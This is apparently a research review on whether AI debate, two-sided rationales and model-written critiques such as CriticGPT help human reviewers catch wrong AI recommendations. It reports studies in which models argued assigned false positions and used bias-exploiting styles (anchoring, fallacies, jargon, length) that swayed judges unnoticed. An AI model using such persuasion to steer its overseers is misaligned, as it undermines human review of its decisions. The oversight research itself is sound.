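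The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement paired with it was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. They wrote at the same time, so neither had the advantage of going second.

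Each debater also had to stay consistent with a broader position. The debater defending the false statement about supersonic flight had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so its opponent could cite Concorde. This requirement may have made some false statements easier to refute than a typical mistake in a benefit decision, which has no famous counterexample.

The five experiments had 507 participants. In the two most relevant ones, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant. Participants each judged one pair of statements before and after, and were told not to look anything up. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate (p = .028), but did not change significantly among those who questioned a consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

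These tests compare each group with itself, and Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy among people. The groups started ten points apart. Afterwards the debate group was nine points ahead, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few people. People could also ask the consultant questions but could only read the debates, so the methods differed in more than the number of debaters.

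The debate group's gain is harder to interpret because the group started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Part of the rise could be a recovery from an unlucky start. The group finished with 53 right answers out of 92, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in 11.

### How people changed their answers

The published figures from both studies imply the following rates, shown separately for people who started with a right answer and people who started with a wrong one.

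| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

If people changed their answers at random, the two rates in each row would be about the same, as they are for the consultant in the last row. The consultant was wrong half the time, and people abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones, which is what would happen if they were deferring to it. After a debate, people were about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Starting with many wrong answers by chance can't explain that difference, so the debates did help people tell which side was right.

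People corrected no more wrong answers with debate than with consultancy. Debate did better because people more often kept answers that were already right. In consultancy, people abandon a right answer mostly when the consultant argues for the wrong one, which the experiment makes it do half the time. A model that is right 90% of the time would mislead far fewer people, so adding an opponent would prevent fewer mistakes.

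Carro and colleagues also asked people beforehand about the general topic, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. Among those who held the false general belief, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44% after they read a debate, so most still chose the false statement. Accuracy among the rest rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own, and people who start at 20% have more room to improve.

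### Debate against a model that is usually right

Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with an ordinary recommendation. Participants gave the right final answer in about 84% of consultancies in which the consultant argued for it, and in about 37% of those in which the consultant argued against it. Suppose people responded in the same way to a recommendation that was right with probability *p*. Their accuracy would be

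0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*).

People with one-sided advice would do as well as people did after debates, when 70% were right, if *p*, the chance that the model is right, were about 0.7. Debate would therefore be better only if the model were wrong more than about 30% of the time. If the model were right 90% of the time, people with one-sided advice would reach about 79%, nine percentage points more than with debate.

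The fact-checking study gave a break-even error rate of 40%, so the two estimates are fairly close despite different models and tasks. Both are uncertain. People might defer more to a model with a good record than to these consultants, which would raise the break-even rate. The rate would be lower if wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections.

### Confidence and voting

If judges were more confident when they were right, an organisation could send the decisions they were less sure of to someone else. Consultancy undermines this approach. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and also improved accuracy.

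After debates, more confident judgements were more likely to be right. In a pool of participants from several of the experiments, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of judgements reached that level. An organisation could use confidence to help decide which cases need another look, but it couldn't safely skip the rest, because a quarter of the high-confidence judgements were wrong.

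Rahman and colleagues measured the match between confidence and correctness with the Brier score, the average of

(confidence − outcome)².

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by reporting 50% every time.

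Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote might reduce the effect of individual judges' biases. Carro and colleagues tested this after their experiments by sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but had not voted together. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards (p = .028). Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%.

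Voting accounts for little of that rise. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individual judgements were right after the debate. By the formula, a majority of three should then be right 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved. Voting added about four percentage points and required three times as many people. Weighting votes by confidence produced two more right decisions among the 72 groups. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

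Group discussion didn't improve accuracy in one experiment, in which 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Reviewers who vote separately may therefore be as accurate as a panel that meets, with less risk of false confidence.

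### When the judge is also a model

An organisation could save reviewers' time by having a weaker or cheaper model judge the debates. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges, with mixed results. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 (p = .044) but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 (p = .068). Accuracy also fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. None of the three open models they tested improved significantly.

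The larger models already had most of the facts, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. But debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% with a false belief.

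Panels of seven model judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. Panels of different models did better after discussion, but their members also had different personas, so it's unclear whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

Rahman and colleagues found model judges more promising. GPT-4o was right 70% of the time after debates, about the same as people, and 78.5% when it imitated a participant's background and beliefs, which the debaters also knew. Debate beat consultancy for every kind of model judge in that study. The two papers differ in their models, topics and sources of evidence, so neither settles whether a model could replace a human judge, but they do show that a result with model judges may not hold for people.

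### From a debate to one opposing case

A reviewer who receives a recommendation and one opposing case sees both sides, but the exchange ends after a single reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives some idea of how much further replies would help, although its judge is a model. The paper compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer.

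| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| A separate case for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing both sides. Letting the debaters respond to each other added 0.3 points on easier questions and 3.7 on harder ones. In another test, the judge was as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates. If people respond similarly, adding a single opposing case to one-sided advice could provide much of the benefit of a debate.

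The lack of a reply to the opposing case may matter more in ordinary review, because the recommendation is usually right. The opposing case then supports the wrong decision and goes unanswered. Even if a lie is easier to refute than to defend, this helps the reviewer only when somebody refutes it. In the holiday example, a traveller who stopped reading after one reply would choose Bali without learning about the passport. A designer could let the model briefly answer the opposing case, although these studies didn't test this with a visible recommendation.

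Another difference is that judges in both human studies gave their own answer before they read any arguments. Debate then helped them mainly by making them less likely to abandon a right answer. A reviewer who begins with the model's recommendation may have no answer of her own to keep. Asking her to decide first might make review more like these experiments. But in the exercise-choosing experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, deciding first didn't protect people from a one-sided explanation of why their choice was worse.

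Debate judges also didn't see a recommendation. When the model is usually right, its recommendation is a useful clue, but it also tempts a reviewer to defer. A reviewer also has the case file, whereas the people who read about supersonic aircraft could only compare the two texts. Their 58% is therefore a poor forecast for a reviewer who checks the boiler invoice in the file, though it may indicate how one who never opens the file would do.

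## Do reviewers follow the sounder argument or the better-written one?

A reviewer who never opens the file has only the two texts to go on. She might weigh the reasons they give or side with whichever is better written. It is hard to tell which she did from her decision, because either way she accepts one text and rejects the other. A researcher can test this by rewriting one text without changing its facts and seeing whether reviewers' decisions change.

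### What readers mean by "stronger"

In the fact-checking study, Si and colleagues asked participants to explain each judgement in their own words. Among people who read a two-sided rationale, 41.8% of the explanations were based on which text seemed stronger. In many others, as with the *Citizen Kane* claim, people said that both texts supported the same answer. People who judged correctly also mentioned factual errors and bad reasoning in the wrong text.

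A "stronger" argument could be sounder or merely more convincing. One participant commented on the reasoning, writing that the refutation "seems more logically sound". Another thought the supporting text was "trying too hard" and preferred the refutation's plain, simple style. Style can be a clue to soundness, though, because a writer with little evidence may well try too hard.

The two conflicting texts about Joe Torre's rank gave the same number of wins, and both cited Wikipedia. Nothing in either text showed which rank was right, so a reader who didn't already know the answer but found one text stronger must have been responding to something other than evidence. Some participants chose the wrong one. Taking longer doesn't seem to have helped, because the time people spent on two-sided rationales had practically no correlation with their accuracy (r = −0.008).

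An argument may also seem strong because it appeals to the reader's values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people advice from three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Participants most often (40% of the time) chose to consult an adviser that reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the decision those values counted against. This choice doesn't show whose advice they followed. Still, a reviewer who cares about vulnerable claimants might overrate a weak argument for granting a claim because it mentions vulnerability.

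Being correct may help an argument less than one would hope. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered puzzles in subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the correct answer made the model more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. When participants received no feedback, a model that had argued for the wrong answer in every earlier conversation persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

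The puzzles were unusually misleading. In a trial run, people choosing between two answers got only 47% right, so the false answer often felt natural. Benefit claims may not be as misleading. But reviewers resemble the participants who got no feedback, since an agency seldom learns which of its decisions were wrong.

The substance of an argument has some effect on reviewers. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read both sides accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, even though they couldn't check the answers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* reports a cleaner comparison, though with models as judges. In all eight match-ups, a model that had the arguments from the real appeal case won more often than the same model without them. Since the same model wrote for both sides, the better material probably made the difference.

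### Changing how one side argues

The most direct test with people is a preregistered experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Each of 369 participants read one debate about a detective story, but not the story itself. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Participants earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the right side.

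In most of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement. It kept returning to facts from its opening statement (anchoring), relied on a logical fallacy, used professional jargon, or was long-winded. That side accused the culprit about as often as it accused the innocent suspect.

People chose the altered side about 59% of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the styles had made no difference. Liu and colleagues estimate the shift at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = .002).

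| Style | Shift towards the altered side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Logical fallacy | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

None of the four styles had a significant effect alone, and the experiment can't rank them, because only about 75 people read each one.

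The fallacy result is the most direct evidence on whether people follow the sounder argument. A fallacy makes an argument worse, so readers who were weighing soundness should have moved away from it. The estimate is that readers moved toward it instead, and the interval makes a loss of more than about four points unlikely. The result for length is harder to interpret because the longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, which may explain some of their appeal.

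The raw percentages are also less consistent than the average suggests, because the styles appear to have helped only the second speaker. People chose the first speaker in 71% of the unaltered debates, in 67% of those where the first speaker used one of the styles, and in 50% of those where the second speaker did. But only 72 people read an unaltered debate, so the 71% could easily be ten points too high or too low. The 8.6 points depend mostly on the comparison between the two kinds of altered debate, which involves 297 people and is much more reliable.

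Few participants could tell what had happened. When asked afterwards, 30% identified the altered side and 11% identified the technique. People who had read an unaltered debate were almost as likely to say they had noticed biased arguing (49%) as people who had read an altered one (about 55%).

People who identified the altered side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%, p = .014). They may have discounted its arguments, or they may have been quicker to call a side biased once they had rejected it. The two groups were about equally accurate (52% against 51%). The altered side was right about half the time, so someone who distrusts it rejects about as many right answers as wrong ones. A reviewer trained to distrust slick writing would have the same problem, because slick writing can be correct.

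Participants who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Those who had judged debates before were no more accurate than those who hadn't. People who knew detective stories well did worse than people who didn't (42% against 58%), though the difference was barely statistically significant.

### When people cite the evidence

About two-thirds of the participants explained their choice, and the researchers sorted 242 of these explanations by the main reason. Only 17 were based on comparing the quality of the arguments. Most were based on facts of the case, such as who had the opportunity or whose behaviour looked suspicious.

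People who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for everyone else. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that telling reviewers to look for physical evidence would help, and it looks much weaker once the stories are separated. Of the 56 people who cited physical evidence, 53 had read one of the two stories that participants found easiest.

| Story | Cited physical evidence | Gave another reason |
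|---|---|---|
| The stolen necklace | 85% right (29 of 34) | 25% right (4 of 16) |
| The missing quarterback | 63% right (12 of 19) | 76% right (31 of 41) |

In the necklace story, heel marks in the carpet pointed to the thief, so people who noticed the physical evidence had more or less found the answer. In the quarterback story, though, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse. Advice to look for the decisive clue would have been useful, but people could follow it only if they already knew which clue was decisive.

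People who cited evidence may still have been influenced by style. In altered debates, those who relied on physical evidence chose the altered side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who gave an explanation. One participant found the wrong side of the necklace debate, which was argued at length, more persuasive because it mentioned a colonel's baggy suit, whose large pockets could have hidden the necklace. The pockets were a real detail from the story, so the participant seemed to have weighed the evidence, but the longer text may have made that detail seem important.

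A reviewer's written reasons are therefore poor evidence that the quality of the writing didn't sway her. When an agency asks reviewers to justify their decisions, they may copy facts from whichever text persuaded them.

### How far the detective stories generalise

Liu and colleagues probably found a larger effect than ordinary differences in writing would produce. Before the experiment, they showed the debates to six language models and kept an altered version only if it moved at least one of them towards the altered side and moved none away. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from styles that had already swayed a model. The researchers also told the debaters to use these styles, which a model might not use when asked for an ordinary opposing case.

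Substance also had unusually little influence on judgments about the stories. Participants were right only about 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance and worse than in the debates about COVID-19 or unfamiliar science. Style can matter most when readers can't tell which side has the better case. People who had the story in front of them could have checked for the heel marks themselves, much as a reviewer can check for the boiler invoice.

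### Which text comes first

Participants in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). In the unaltered debates the difference was larger, at 75% against 32%. Overall, people chose the first speaker 63% of the time when it was right and 59% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of only four points.

Liu and colleagues regard this as an advantage of speaking first, but their design can't establish that. The order was fixed within each story, so they compared two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first with two others in which it spoke second. The second pair may have had less obvious culprits. As a weak check, the model judges' verdicts on the unaltered debates were right 5 times out of 12 for the first pair and 8 out of 12 for the second, so the second pair wasn't harder for models.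 People may still have found it harder, and four stories are too few to settle the question.

An experiment on shopping avoids this problem by randomizing the order in which people read two sources. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products. Participants rated each product three times: after reading its description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and after reading the other. The researchers edited the summaries to make some positive and some negative, and the two sources sometimes conflicted.

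The AI summaries influenced participants more when shown before the reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently said the reviews were more helpful, even when the summary had changed their ratings more, so they seem to have underestimated the summary's influence.

If reviewers judge claims the way shoppers judged cameras, they will form their view from the rationale that comes first, and a model-written counterargument that comes second will be unlikely to change it. The parallel is loose, since shoppers may have trusted the reviews because customers wrote them, whereas a model writes both the rationale and the counterargument. Negative summaries also influenced people more than positive ones, so a counterargument that criticizes a recommendation might be more persuasive wherever it appears.

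Studies of models have found advantages both in speaking first and in speaking last. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas, the model acting as judge usually favoured the second debater. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that, in discussions among one stronger and two weaker models, the stronger one had 21 percentage points more influence on the group's answer when it spoke first than when it spoke last. The results may differ because the second debater can rebut the first in front of the judge, while later speakers in a group discussion can go along with what they have just heard. A reviewer reading a rationale and a counterargument is partly in both situations, so a designer can't safely assume which position has the advantage.

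### Length, detail and tone

A longer explanation makes people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, given only the question and the model's explanation. In one set of experiments, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The shortest gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

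Readers were more confident in the model's answers when its explanations were longer, but about a hundred words of reasons did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by calculating how often a participant gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% for readers of long explanations and 57% for readers of the bare statements, which is not a meaningful difference.

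*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people rating ordinary AI responses perceived longer ones as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Information density had almost no correlation with how factual a response seemed. The correlations with length were small, and longer responses may sometimes really have been more factual, but a reviewer could easily mistake a long case against a recommendation for a well-supported one.

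*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), by contrast, found that neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how far it persuaded people. However, tailoring the answers to the user lengthened them by only 21 words and also made them easier to read. The researchers caution that they can't separate the effects of length and readability from those of the other changes they made. Length seems to raise confidence in some settings, but small differences in length may not matter.

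Detail and tone also interact. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 people that varied how many facts, statistics and sources a response contained and how confident it sounded. Participants marked how strongly they believed a statement before and after reading the response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also shifted the strength of people's beliefs, but led fewer people to change sides. That resembles the finding by Marusich and colleagues that extremely persuasive explanations were no more effective than neutral ones. A measured opposing case with a few statistics may be more likely to mislead reviewers than a rant, which few readers will mistake for good evidence.

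People quite often moved away from the position in the response they had just read, and they did so more often when it expressed low confidence. Often they had misunderstood which side the response supported. A heading such as "Reasons to grant" would prevent some of that confusion.

Polish alone can make a text more believable. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people trusted fluent, well-structured output whether or not it was accurate, and trusted text with references even when the references were invented. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested texts about artificial sweeteners that AI models had passed along about a hundred times. Readers rated the resulting versions between half a point and a full point more credible on a seven-point scale, whether the original was cautious or assertive. Readers' stated intentions changed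 less than their credibility ratings, so those ratings may overstate how much polish would affect an actual decision.

### How an average can hide the damage

A simple model shows why an experiment could miss all this. It is an illustration and hasn't been fitted to any of these studies. Suppose a reviewer compares two texts, one of which supports the right decision. She chooses correctly with probability

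Φ((*v* + *b*)/σ).

Here *v* is the true side's advantage in substance, as far as the reviewer can perceive it, and *b* is its advantage in polish, which is negative when the wrong side is better written. σ is the noise in her judgement from everything unrelated to either text, such as tiredness. Φ, the normal cumulative distribution, turns the result into a probability that is 50% when the result is zero and approaches 100% as the true side's advantage grows.

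In the table, *v*/σ = 0.5 represents a reviewer who only reads the texts, and *v*/σ = 2 represents one who has also checked the file.

| | Reads the texts only (*v*/σ = 0.5) | Has checked the file (*v*/σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True side better written (*b*/σ = 0.5) | 84% | 99% |
| Equally well written (*b* = 0) | 69% | 98% |
| Wrong side better written (*b*/σ = −0.5) | 50% | 93% |

If the true side is better written in half the cases and worse written in the other half, the reviewer who only reads the texts will be right 67% of the time on average, compared with 69% if the two sides were always equally well written. An experiment would need thousands of judgements to detect that two-point difference. But her accuracy differs by 34 points between the two halves, from 84% when the true side is better written to 50% when it is worse written.

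The effect in the detective stories corresponds to a *b*/σ of about 0.22. For a reviewer with the same *v*/σ of 0.5, that would mean 76% accuracy when the true side had the advantage and 61% when the false side had it. Average accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point. This is one reason a respectable average for two-sided text or debate doesn't show that people follow the sounder argument in every case.

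Equalising the prose removes the difference in polish, whereas checking the file makes that difference matter less, shrinking the swing from 34 points to about six. If reviewers do check when an opposing case shows them where to look, the quality of the writing becomes a minor worry.

In the same model, suppose the text for the recommended decision is always better written, with *b*/σ = 0.5 in its favour. A reviewer who only reads the texts would accept 84% of right recommendations and catch 50% of wrong ones. If the texts were equally polished, she would accept 69% of right recommendations and catch 69% of wrong ones. If 90% of recommendations are right, her accuracy would be about 81% in the first case and 69% in the second.

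Better writing on the recommended side therefore signals the model's recommendation to reviewers, which raises their accuracy but hides some of the model's errors. When the two texts are equally well written, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations is slightly wider (38 points against 34), so reviewers are a little better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, even though they make worse decisions overall. An agency that wants to benefit from the model's track record would do better to show the recommendation openly than to let the quality of the writing reveal it.

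The moral-dilemma debates gave conflicting evidence on whether models write better for the side they recommend. An agency could test this by having people rate a sample of its own paired texts for clarity, without telling them which decision the model recommended.

### Making the two sides more equal

Length is the easiest difference to control. The results on explanation length suggest that an agency could cut both texts to a few sentences without making reviewers less discerning, as long as the decisive facts stayed in. A maximum length would be better than a target, because a model that has to write 100 words in favour of a hopeless claim will pad or invent, as GPT-3.5 did when it counted proposed missions as visits to Neptune. A maximum also lets reviewers see when a text is short because there is little to say.

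The effect of order is harder to remove. Even when the two texts are in columns side by side, people read one of them first. A system could pick at random which side goes first, which would stop the order from favouring refusals over grants in the long run. In the model, however, this only makes *b* positive for some claimants and negative for others, which is fairer but hardly more accurate. Showing the texts to two reviewers in opposite orders would reveal some of the claims whose outcome depended on the order, since the reviewers would tend to disagree about them, but it would double the work.

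A designer also has to choose between a counterargument that answers the rationale and two texts written independently. Independent texts give neither side the last word, but neither text can address mistakes in the other. That would be a real loss for the heating claim, because the counterargument is most useful there for explaining why the balance in the bank statement is out of date.

Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from courtrooms and competitive debating. Before deciding, the reviewer would rate how well the evidence supports each side, whether the logic holds, and whether each side has answered the other. They cite research in which checklists and similar aids made real judges' decisions more consistent, but they didn't test such aids on readers of AI debates. More consistent decisions also aren't necessarily more accurate. If good writing makes a text's claims look better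 supported than they are, reviewers could make the same mistake when filling in a checklist.

The most awkward choice is how to handle tone. A model could rewrite both texts in the same plain style, without jargon or words such as "clearly", but this could also remove an honest "the report may not cover this" from the weaker side and leave the two looking equally sound. In *Lost Before Translation*, repeated handling by AI models made cautious text sound more certain.

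Steyvers and colleagues took the opposite approach and used tone to convey the model's confidence. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for people who read ordinary explanations. They then simulated a system that sounded unsure when the model was unsure, by keeping only the judgements in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those judgements, readers' confidence was more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though, because they could see that the model might be wrong but most had no way to work out the right answer.

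In the heating claim, this would make the case for refusal sound confident and the case for granting the claim sound hesitant whenever the model leaned towards refusal. The reviewer would learn something true about the model's assessment, but the opposing case would be weakest when the model was confidently wrong. If both texts were neutral and the model's confidence was given separately as a number, she could at least see which part of her impression came from the evidence and which from the model's assessment of it.

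## Do lists of flaws, or evidence without a recommendation, work better than an opposing case?

An opposing case is persuasive writing, so its style can sway a reviewer regardless of its merits. Two alternatives rely less on persuasion and give the reviewer more to check: a critique, which is a list of flaws, and "evaluative AI", in which the system presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

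Critiques help people find more flaws, but researchers have rarely measured how critiques affect people's judgments of answers that have no flaws. Evidence without a recommendation has mixed results. The most promising version shows people short quotations with no argument.

### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to find faults in summaries. One task was to summarise the setting of a story told by a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the video game.

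People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries written to mislead. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model's list. They took about as many from it as unaided people found, so they seem to have added only about half that number themselves. The model may have already listed the flaws they would have noticed, or they may have stopped looking sooner.

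McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code written by ChatGPT. They trained a critic called CriticGPT, from the same family as GPT-4, in four main steps:

1. Programmers added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. The programmers rated several critiques of the altered code.
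3. A second model learned to predict those ratings.
4. Further training made CriticGPT more likely to write critiques that the second model rated highly.

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of code. In one example, a program was supposed to open only the files in a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether each file's path began with that name. CriticGPT quoted the line containing the check and wrote that someone could get around it by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer can test this in seconds by trying "/safedir2".

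CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did.

Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, and included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments, which suggests that they were checking at least some of them. However, their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

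### Catching more bugs and inventing more

A longer list is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *λ* × number of quoted passages.

Raising *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and make more false claims. The researchers don't know which setting would help reviewers most.

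The answer depends partly on how often the code is correct. The main tests can't show this effect because every piece of code had a known bug. In the earlier terms for opposing cases, they measured something like *G*, the gain on wrong answers, but not *L*, the loss on right ones, so a critic that made reviewers reject everything would have done well.

In another test, closer to ordinary review, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. People who rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

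This is good evidence that critiques direct attention to answers worth rechecking, but the two percentages don't measure the same thing. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate recheck without critiques. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticisms. In the other 76%, the reviewer spent time on a criticism that did not substantially change the rating.

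Research on peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers, has since addressed the same trade-off. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat missed weaknesses and unsupported criticisms as separate risks, because fixing the first means adding criticisms and fixing the second means removing them. Their system checks each criticism against a specific passage and searches separately for missed weaknesses. It then stops, continues or defers the decision.

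A critique can also narrow what people look for. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) draws this lesson from a feasibility study in which a detailed AI critique could cover a wide range of evidence but could also influence which issues human supervisors noticed. Similarly, in the summary experiment, people given a list of flaws added fewer of their own.

### Why a pinpointed flaw is cheaper to check

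The case for critique depends on the assumption, stated by Saunders and colleagues, that checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. A reviewer looking for an error has to consider every line, but with a comment attached to one line, she knows where to look and what she should see if the comment is right.

Whether she bothers to look depends on the cost. Let *q* be the chance that a check will reveal a wrong decision, *V* the value of correcting it, and *c* the cost of the check, with *V* and *c* both in minutes of her time. The check is worthwhile if

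*qV* > *c*.

Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and correcting it is worth an hour of a reviewer's time. Checking a recommendation is then worth six minutes on average. If the reviewer needs 20 minutes to read the whole file, she has a reason to accept the recommendation without reading it. If a critique names the one document that would reveal an error, she can check that document in a minute, so checking is worthwhile.

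Suppose the critique lists ten flaws, each taking a minute to check, and nothing indicates which one matters. Checking them all takes ten minutes for the same six-minute benefit. Invented flaws therefore do more harm than the occasional false rejection, because they can make the whole list not worth reading.

A general argument usually takes more work to check than a pinpointed flaw. If an opposing case claims that the applicant "managed her money responsibly", the reviewer can't settle it with any single document in the file. But an opposing case can also be specific, like the counterargument about the boiler, which refers to one invoice and one report. Some criticisms are also hard to check. To confirm that "no document shows the balance on 3 March", the reviewer has to look through every document. Claims are easier to check when they refer to a particular passage, and a designer could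 require such a reference for every claim in an opposing case.

Another way to reduce this downside is to split a decision into parts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on an assistant that made a separate recommendation for each legal requirement of a default judgment, a ruling a court can make when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers with the assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its right recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement, so following it usually helped. The results are encouraging, but they don't show how reviewers would have done with one recommendation for the whole case.

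Splitting a task into smaller subtasks doesn't always help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items for which the AI had low confidence. Some people answered subtasks without seeing the AI's answers, and others received "Top-2" assistance, which showed them its answers. On items the AI got right, Top-2 assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over unaided work. People who answered subtasks scored 25.1 points below the Top-2 group, or about eight points below unaided work. The subtask group showed less sign of overreliance, but it also lost the benefit of the AI's correct answers.

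### When every fact is right but the weighing is wrong

Critiques work best when an error is in one specific place. McAleese and colleagues warn that a complex bug can be spread across many lines, which makes it hard to point to or explain. They tested mostly short pieces of code and didn't investigate such bugs.

Decisions about people have a similar difficulty. Suppose the model's rationale for refusing the heating claim cites the boiler invoice, the engineer's report and the dates correctly, then concludes that the payment wasn't necessary because the applicant had waited since January. A critique that checks each sentence against the file could find nothing wrong, because the mistake, if it is one, lies in giving more weight to the delay than to the danger.

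The model could add "the rationale gives too much weight to the delay" to its list, but the reviewer can't check that against a document. To judge it, she needs the reasons on the other side, which an opposing case provides. She also can't judge the weighing by counting flaws, because the rationale for a correct refusal may contain five small errors while the rationale for a wrong one contains a single omission. Saunders and colleagues' model had to produce a criticism even of a perfect answer, so they used a separate score to decide whether to ask for one.

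### Evidence for and against each option

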